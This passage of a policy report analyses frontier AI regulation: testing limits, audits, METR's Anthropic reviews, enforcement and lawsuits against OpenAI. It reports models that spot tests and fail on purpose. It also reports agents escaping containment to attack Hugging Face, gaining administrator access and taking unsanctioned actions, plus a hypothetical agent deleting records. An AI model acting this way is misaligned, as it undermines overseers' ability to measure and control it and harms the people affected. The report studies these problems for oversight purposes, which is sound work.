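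The rule would also have been particularly hard on developers that publish their models' weights, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone can remove its safeguards. That is a good reason to take more care before publishing, as supporters of the rule could argue, but a vague prohibition gives developers little idea of how much care is enough.

The measurement problem is a strong argument against the broad wording but a weaker one against limiting release at all. A narrower law could forbid release when a model reaches a tier that its developer had defined as unacceptable. The EU's Code works roughly this way, since signatories may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. A developer could still set its tiers too high. China does not leave the final decision to the company, because the authorities can refuse the filing.

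### What the tests can and cannot show

It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a mock hospital network once, the testers know that it can. But if a model would succeed in 1 percent of attempts and the testers make 100, there is about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that every attempt fails and they miss the ability. A criminal who could make 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The testers would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that the success rate was below 1 percent.

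Even 300 failures would be evidence only about the methods the testers used. A model may fail with a simple prompt and succeed when it has hacking software, more time to reason or some extra training. Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly found that scores on hacking tasks rose when testers gave models more computation. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. The Code therefore requires testers to match the effort of likely attackers, though nobody can be sure what attackers will invent after release.

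Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, and that this had made testing before release less reliable. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its models sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. The problem is greatest for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its developer. A test of whether it can write working malware is less vulnerable, but a model that detects the test could still hide that ability by failing on purpose.

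The system that was tested may also differ from the one people later use. Companies change a model's safeguards, instructions and other software without changing its name. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, but the model kept the same name, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied the identification codes that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers. They made 69,600 observations of six named models over two months and found that none of the names, including those for supposedly fixed versions, pointed reliably to a single configuration. This makes it harder for a regulator to know which system a test result describes, although a new code doesn't mean that a model became more dangerous.

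Even with a perfect measurement, someone would still have to decide what score is good enough. The EU leaves that decision to developers, and China's 90 percent threshold applies to a different set of problems. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the science of measuring AI safety as relatively immature in China and elsewhere. If a government set a passing score anyway, companies would have a reason to train their models for the official test, and a higher score would then be weaker evidence of how a model behaves in other situations.

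Testing can also cause harm. To measure a model's full ability, testers have to remove its safeguards and give it tools, as OpenAI did before its models attacked Hugging Face. The Code tells developers to secure such evaluations. A law that requires harder tests without requiring better containment would make accidents like the Hugging Face attack more likely.

These problems are good reasons not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but tests can still inform many useful decisions that don't need such proof. If a model completes a dangerous task, its developer has enough evidence to add safeguards, even if a failure would not have reliably shown that the model was incapable of the task. Testers can also find flaws that a company can fix before release, as the American centre did with ChatGPT Agent. If they give each new model the same test with the same tools and effort, they can see whether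 the danger is growing, even if nobody agrees on the pass mark.

Drug regulators face a similar problem. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000. Regulators still require trials before approval, because trials reveal the more common dangers, and they collect reports after approval to find the rare ones. The monitoring in the EU's Code serves the same purpose for AI models, but a developer cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

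## Independent audits of developers

An auditor can check facts that a test of the model can't show, namely whether the developer ran the test before or after release, whether anyone with authority read the result, and whether engineers ever switched on the promised safeguards.

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to run a hacking test before every release, and to have the head of safety approve any model that breaks into a mock network in more than a fifth of attempts. An auditor would ask for the test logs, the approval and the release date. If a model that needed approval got it two days after release, the auditor would report a breach, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

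### What Illinois requires

From January 1, 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

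The developer chooses the auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the findings.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published under the Act. The developer can set security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or forbidding notes and copies.

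The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to make the rules stick
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts
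- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. It must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

Some of the wording in the engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly limits what the audit can achieve. The audit covers the section on safety frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would examine how a company handles incidents mainly through the commitments in its framework. The Attorney General gets the report only "with redactions", even on request, although a clause on public records implies that the state may hold an unredacted copy. The bill also penalizes a developer that skips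 its audit, but sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report.

### Other audit schemes

| Scheme | Status | Start | Who picks the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Would have been January 2026 | Developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | January 2028 | Developer |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Developer |
| California's AB 1 | Bill, introduced on December 7, 2026 | Only if it passes | State |

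SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would also have let developers choose their auditors, but it would have given the state more control over the audits. A state agency would have written binding rules for them, and the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted reports. The bill would also have penalised auditors who knowingly misrepresented material facts.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are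 due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards for those controls are settled. This does little harm if the main audit work starts in February, but it makes an auditor's suitability harder to judge in December.

The Accord is also vague about what kind of outsider a company needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". On that reading, a company could keep the pledge by hiring people to test its models, without ever having anyone check its conduct. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. This is a good question, although Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who can do this work.

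The White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This matters in Illinois because SB 315 lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal regime. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that this regime must require independent audits, a condition that California and New York do not impose. A voluntary promise to hire an auditor would probably not be enough.

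AB 1 would change SB 53 much more. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) explains that the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large developers. Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. They would report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also expand the definition of an incident to cover losses of control like those of summer 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

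The bill also defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, which would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell. Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses the bill in *RTFB*, says it lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. The state's Attorney General co-sponsors the bill, and several OpenAI employees have spoken in its favour. The legislature still has to pass it, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a draft federal bill would block state laws on model development for three years.

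### When the company picks its own auditor

The usual problem with private audits is that the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. SB 315 removes the crudest financial pressure on auditors by barring developers from offering a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five years. A harsh first report puts the remaining $8 million at risk, even though no payment depends on its findings.

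Economists ran an unusually good experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test how much this matters. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the pollution regulator. In some ways the safeguards were stricter than those in SB 315. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could ban dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

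In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded that auditors often hadn't taken all the measurements they reported. The audit results were widely distrusted. Plants in the study paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things at once over two years:

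- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

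Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 6 percent of audits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants where they did not have to compete for the business. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

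Average pollution also fell in the group of plants with the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

### What the Gujarat result means for AI

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires and pays them, and that safeguards that exist on paper can fail badly. It doesn't show which change helped most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes support one another. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the work, and re-checks are a weak incentive if auditors can still win customers through a reputation for leniency.

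SB 315 includes none of the four changes. AB 1 includes a version of the first, since the state would assign the evaluators. Illinois could add re-checks without rewriting much of its law. A second team would review a random sample of the test logs and approvals that the auditor relied on.

Other parts of the experiment are much harder to copy. A second team can measure sulphur dioxide at the same chimney and compare the numbers, but two honest experts could read the same safety tests and disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. A re-check would therefore be less able to expose a biased judgement. Records are easier to re-check, because whether a release came before its approval is a matter of fact.

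Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of companies will need an audit under SB 315. An auditor with two clients can't easily afford to lose one, so the small market makes the conflict of interest worse. It also leaves the state fewer auditors to assign, though a government could still choose the auditor itself from only three candidates.

Perhaps the largest difference is the standard auditors apply. Gujarat's auditors compared a reading with a legal limit, whereas an Illinois auditor will compare a company's conduct largely with promises the company wrote. Fixing the auditor's incentives would make the audits more honest, but the promises might still be too easy to keep.

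### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done some of the most detailed outside reviews of a developer so far. In October 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on whether the company's models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals Anthropic did not intend. METR assessed whether Anthropic's claim about this risk was right, rather than auditing compliance as SB 315 requires, but it faced the same problems of access, independence and secrecy.

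Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could redact their review or veto its publication. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback led to small changes but did not alter their conclusions.

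The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do such harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their endorsement is much weaker than the headline conclusion suggests, because it could stop holding as soon as the models improve.

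Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably, which is a good argument for SB 315's rule that auditors must see unredacted documents.

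METR then got much more access to Anthropic, but more of its review had to be kept secret. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and in October a METR team began to receive it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and explain which important evidence it had to leave out, but readers couldn't check the reasoning for themselves.

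A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An auditor under SB 315 could easily face the same kind of dispute, because checking whether a company followed its rules for dangerous models sometimes requires deciding whether a model was dangerous enough for the rules to apply.

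Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

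The criticism about authority is right, because a developer can end a voluntary review whenever it wants. But METR's work gives reason to doubt the suggestion that it cannot be critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion. Still, a reviewer can publish honest criticism and also be more lenient than one with no ties to the developer, and nobody has run the equivalent of Gujarat's re-checks to test whether METR is.

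### The objections to compulsory audits

In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is a shortage of auditors. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects SB 315's requirements to shrink the pool of auditors considerably at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence.

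The delay until 2028 helps with this. Illinois gave companies almost eighteen months from the law's signing, which firms that already audit cybersecurity could use to hire AI specialists. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) suggests that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one. The Accord should also create paid work for auditors a year before the Illinois duty starts. With so few companies to audit, even five or six competent teams might be enough, although that would leave regulators little choice if one did poor work.

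The lack of a settled standard is more serious. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is no established practice for deciding whether a frontier developer has managed catastrophic risk properly. The law firm Cooley notes that, unlike the financial and privacy audits that companies know, these audits call for complex judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. Auditors can check dates, approvals and test records without a new standard. They will have much more trouble judging whether a developer has kept a promise to apply safeguards "as appropriate", and two auditors might reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

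Developers also worry about leaks. An auditor may see test results for unreleased models or learn how a company protects its weights, and a rival or a foreign government would value both. SB 315's security rules are a reasonable response, but an auditor who can't take notes or keep copies will struggle to defend a critical finding if the company disputes it. The state could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to preserve everything the auditor consulted.

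A related worry is that honest reports will be used against the companies that pay for them. Cooley warns that a report could guide regulators or become evidence in a lawsuit, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. The public benefits when a report helps a regulator find violations, but if developers respond by writing less down, auditors will have less to examine.

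The complaint that audits become a formality is the hardest to answer, because a developer with a vague framework can pass easily. SB 315's main safeguard against this is a detailed assessment of internal controls, which requires the auditor to examine who has the power to delay a release and whether that person could use it in practice. In the Hugging Face case, an auditor could ask who at OpenAI let the test continue after the June warning, what they knew, and whether the company's rules allowed it. A yearly audit would probably have come too late to stop the attack, but an evaluator already inside the company, as AB 1 proposes, would at least have had a chance to object.

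## Investigations, penalties and court orders

An auditor who finds that a developer broke its own rules can report the breach, but only a public authority can seek a fine or a court order to stop it. The powers of these authorities differ widely. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, while South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

| Law | Enforcer | How it gets information | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a release |
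|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General | Subpoenas under general law | $1 million per violation | None in SB 53 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney General, plus an office in the Department of Financial Services | Registration, incident reports, subpoenas under general law | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Court order; developers must also register first |
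| Illinois's SB 315 | Attorney General | Redacted audit reports, subpoenas under general law | Civil penalties for large developers | Developers must register first |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Can demand documents and access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
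| China's Interim Measures | Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities | Inspections; companies must explain their training data and algorithms | Set by other laws, such as 5% of turnover for serious privacy breaches | Can refuse a filing or suspend a service |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry | Can demand documents and inspect premises | 30 million won | Can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
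| Japan's AI Promotion Act | No authority with power to punish | Government inquiries | None | None |

### What the enforcers can do

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation was, as Gluck explains. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no other remedy, so a developer could pay the penalty and keep its model on the market. New York's Attorney General can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

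The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services is closer to a specialist regulator. It can write rules, and large developers pay its costs, but it has to leave most violations to the Attorney General. Its own penalties are $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration statement, plus any unpaid fees. A full year of these penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

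None of the three state laws gives the state a right to test a model. An attorney general can demand documents by subpoena, but if the company resists, a judge has to decide whether it must comply.

The AI Office has much stronger powers. It can first ask a developer for documents. If it still can't tell whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, and it can demand access to the source code. It can then tell the developer to fix a breach, reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a developer the same 3 percent for giving misleading answers or refusing access as for breaking the main rules.

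China's regulators depend less on fines because they can keep a service off the market. The Interim Measures set no fines of their own and refer to laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning and order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the breach is serious.

If a developer in South Korea skips its risk assessment, the science ministry must first order it to comply, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The ministry also promised not to fine companies for at least a year from January 2026. Japan's government can look into cases where AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved, but it relies on them to follow the advice.

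### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected fine is larger than what it would gain by breaking the rule:

p × F > G

Here p is the probability of punishment, F is the fine and G is the gain. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises tests that would cost $20 million in staff time, computing power and delay. If the developer skips them, California can fine it up to $1 million for one violation. Even if the state were certain to find out, the developer would be at least $19 million better off.

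In the EU, a developer with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of $300 million for a similar breach. Skipping the tests to gain $20 million becomes unprofitable once the probability of the fine, p, exceeds 20/300, or about 7 percent. A gain of that size is plausible for such a company, which takes in $20 million in revenue roughly every eighteen hours.

A fine capped at a percentage of turnover deters smaller companies less. If a developer's turnover is €600 million, the EU's maximum fine is €18 million, so a violation that gains it €20 million would be profitable even if the fine were certain. Actual fines may also be well below the maximum.

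The formula leaves out several things that can make breaking the rule more expensive, one of which is that a developer may have committed many violations. If every violation drew the maximum penalty, the total would exceed the $20 million gain after 21 violations in California but after only eight in New York, where the penalty for each violation after the first can reach $3 million. California's SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a court would have to decide whether skipping five promised tests before one release is one violation or five.

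A court order can matter much more than a fine. Suppose a developer that skips safety tests has a 50 percent chance of being fined $1 million for each of three violations, so its expected fine is $1.5 million. If losing the case would also delay its next model at a cost of $40 million, the expected cost rises to $21.5 million, of which the fine is only 7 percent, and skipping the tests no longer saves money.

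A developer can also lose customers, contracts or staff when its breach becomes public, even if no court punishes it. These losses are hard to estimate. A bank might avoid an AI supplier that the state is suing, but many customers will care more about whether the product works.

The formula also treats the company as one person, but a manager who skips a test to release a model early may earn a promotion and never pay any of the fine.

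### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

By early September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. He already had some leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a POLITICO report, says that Bonta was one of the officials who approved the company's restructuring in 2025. The approval came with a binding security agreement that included an internal committee to review each model.

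The California Attorney General's office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office's complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoena by refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Without those details, the state can't tell how many of the 80 or more losses of control were serious. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

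On November 16, about seven weeks after the subpoena, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

The complaint relies on two general laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to lie. California alleges that OpenAI's promises of secure testing were misleading, and that the company ignored or missed signs of the escape and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that in another incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

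The other is the law of public nuisance, which covers things, such as pollution, that unreasonably interfere with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. California counties and cities used it against companies that had promoted lead paint, and the case settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The California Attorney General's announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments".

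The nuisance claim looks harder to win than the deception claim. OpenAI could argue that its agents affected particular organisations and that the danger to everyone else is still only hypothetical. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint raises the fear of agents interfering with power grids and hospital systems. A court would have to decide whether that risk is already serious enough to count as a nuisance.

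California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and, as Boone reports, give up any profits from them. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also wants restitution for people and organisations that lost money, and $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant.

The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted a million misled users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Courts have accepted a high count before. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, the courts counted individual communications at $1,250 each, and the penalty after appeal was about $302 million.

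OpenAI has said publicly that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also points to steps it has taken since July, including publishing a technical report, commissioning an outside one, notifying affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards.

There is good evidence that the problem is widespread. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned actions during ten of its evaluation runs. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many developers restrain the models they are testing mainly with other AI systems or with prompts. This is a better argument for rules that cover every developer than for excusing OpenAI, because a company can break the law even if its competitors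 do the same. The safeguards OpenAI added after the attack are also weak evidence that its earlier promises were true.

No ruling had been reported by early December. On November 22, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Why California used general law

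Neither the complaint's caption nor its introduction, which sets out the main allegations, mentions SB 53, and the $2,500 penalty comes from the Unfair Competition Law. The state could still use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets it rely on breaches of other statutes. For example, if the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were also commitments in its published safety framework, breaking them would violate SB 53.

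SB 53 would have been a poor basis for the whole case. California's Office of Emergency Services had already said that the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting, which would have undermined a claim that OpenAI should have reported it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is also narrower than the Unfair Competition Law's, and Bonta could not have used SB 53 to get the court order that the state is seeking.

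Bonta argued publicly that no special AI law was needed. At the press conference, he compared AI models to cars and toys, which companies also may not build or test without proper safeguards if the products could hurt people.

Other AI laws in California may also depend on general law for enforcement. The Institute for Law & AI expects the state to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data but has no enforcement clause. Private groups can invoke the same law, as Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) does against five developers. The state does not appear to have brought a case for SB 53's own penalties yet, although the Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking that law more than once.

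### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida, which is not one of the three states with a frontier AI law, sued OpenAI more than five months before California did. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state filed its complaint in Highlands County on June 1, 2026, against five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts. Four allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, negligence and product liability account for two each, and the other two are for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

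Florida's case concerns the chatbot that the public uses, while California's mainly concerns the company's internal tests. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe even though it gave minors dangerous content, facilitated violence and made users dependent on it. It also alleges that the company collected children's data without parental oversight. State prosecutors had opened a separate criminal investigation in May, after reading the ChatGPT logs of the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. That investigation was still open in June, according to the Florida Attorney General.

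In its lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman, Florida is seeking damages, the surrender of profits, an end to the alleged practices and up to $10,000 per violation. Attorney General James Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Even at the maximum rate, a $1 billion penalty would require 100,000 violations, so a court would probably have to count each user or conversation as a separate violation.

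The Florida Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless" conduct. If this claim succeeded, executives would have a reason to care about penalties that their companies could easily afford. But the state would have to connect Altman to the harm. Executives who fear personal liability may also put less in writing.

### The AI Office's first months

The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. By early December, it did not appear to have announced any such fine or any order to withdraw a model. This is weak evidence that the AI Office is lenient, because the Office can request documents without telling the public, and the Commission must give a developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before imposing a fine.

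EU enforcement against technology companies is also usually slow. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company in December 2025. If a case against an AI developer took as long, the developer could release several new models before the case ended. The power to restrict a model while it is still in use may therefore matter more than the power to fine its developer.

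### Specialist regulators or prosecutors

The main advantage of a specialist regulator is that it can act before anyone is hurt. A regulator with the AI Office's powers could demand a developer's monitoring records during testing and fine the developer for refusing. It would still have to know what to ask for, but it could ask routinely. California's Attorney General, by contrast, began a formal investigation only after the Hugging Face attack.

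A specialist can also tell companies in advance what it expects. Nuisance law has no technical standard for isolating a model during a test, so a developer may not learn what was required until a judge decides, perhaps years later. Boone reports that at least eight states are already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, so different courts could reach different answers.

General law gives prosecutors an advantage when a specialist law does not cover something. In the state's view, SB 53's reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The Unfair Competition Law does not depend on a list of incidents, so Bonta could sue without waiting for the legislature to change SB 53. That flexibility is valuable because AI failures are hard to predict, but it is also why companies complain that general law gives them too little warning.

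Specialist bodies also often have less power than they appear to. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their twenty jurisdictions could act on their findings, and that four in five of the authorities they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. They also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers EU enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. A regulator that depends on developers for information may become reluctant to punish them.

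Attorneys general need less goodwill from the industry, but many are elected, and suing a famous company brings more attention than suing an obscure one that may be more dangerous. They also need technical staff. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". That should help, but a few people will struggle to keep up with several large developers.

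The case for having both a regulator and a prosecutor is strong, because the regulator can find problems early and the prosecutor can deal with those the regulator's rules did not foresee. California already has the prosecutor. According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53's approach also depends on public bodies that can verify developers' claims, but no state body has the AI Office's power to demand access to a model.

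The legislature could start by penalising developers that refuse to hand over safety records. A flat $1 million fine would have the same weakness as SB 53's other penalties, because a developer might pay it to keep damaging evidence private. To make handing over the records cheaper than refusing, the fine would have to grow with each day of delay or with the company's revenue.

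## What an injured person must prove to win damages

Fines go to the government, so a person or firm harmed by an AI system usually has to sue to get compensation. Most of these claims rest on negligence, which requires proof that the defendant was careless, or on product liability, which requires proof that a product was defective.

Suppose a dental practice, run as a small company, pays $300 a month for an AI agent that does its office work. The software company that sells the agent built it on another company's model. A receptionist asks the agent to remove duplicate patient files, and it deletes the whole archive and then the backup. Rebuilding the records costs the practice $40,000, and cancelled appointments cost it another $60,000.

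### What each claim requires

To win in negligence, the practice has to prove four elements:

- Duty: the defendant had to take care to protect people in the practice's position from this kind of harm. This is easier to show against the software company, which took the practice's money, than against the developer, which may never have heard of it.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have.
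- Causation: the records would have survived if the defendant had been careful, and the loss is not too remote a result of the carelessness.
- Damage: the practice suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

American judges sometimes assess breach with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

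B < P × L

Suppose the software company has 50,000 customers, and each year its agent wrongly deletes the archive of one customer in 10,000, causing $100,000 of damage each time. That is five deletions and $500,000 of damage a year. If asking for confirmation before any mass deletion would cost the company $150,000 a year and prevent half of this damage, or $250,000, the company was careless to leave the step out. But the practice needs the failure rate to make this argument, and the company holds that figure.

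In a product liability claim, the injured person must prove that the agent is a product and that it was defective, instead of proving duty and breach. They must still prove causation and damage. The practice has to show that an agent that erases an archive when asked to remove duplicates is less safe than it should be, but not that anyone was careless.

In the United States, the difference is often smaller than it sounds. Every customer gets the same model, so claimants will rarely argue that one copy was faulty. They will usually argue that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate. For a design claim, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. The practice would then have to argue that the confirmation step was such an alternative, using much the same calculation as before.

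### Why the proof is hard

The practice can easily show what the agent did, but it may never learn why. Models are partly random, so repeating the receptionist's instruction a hundred times might not cause another deletion. The software company has the activity logs and the developer has the test results, but even their engineers may not be able to explain the deletion.

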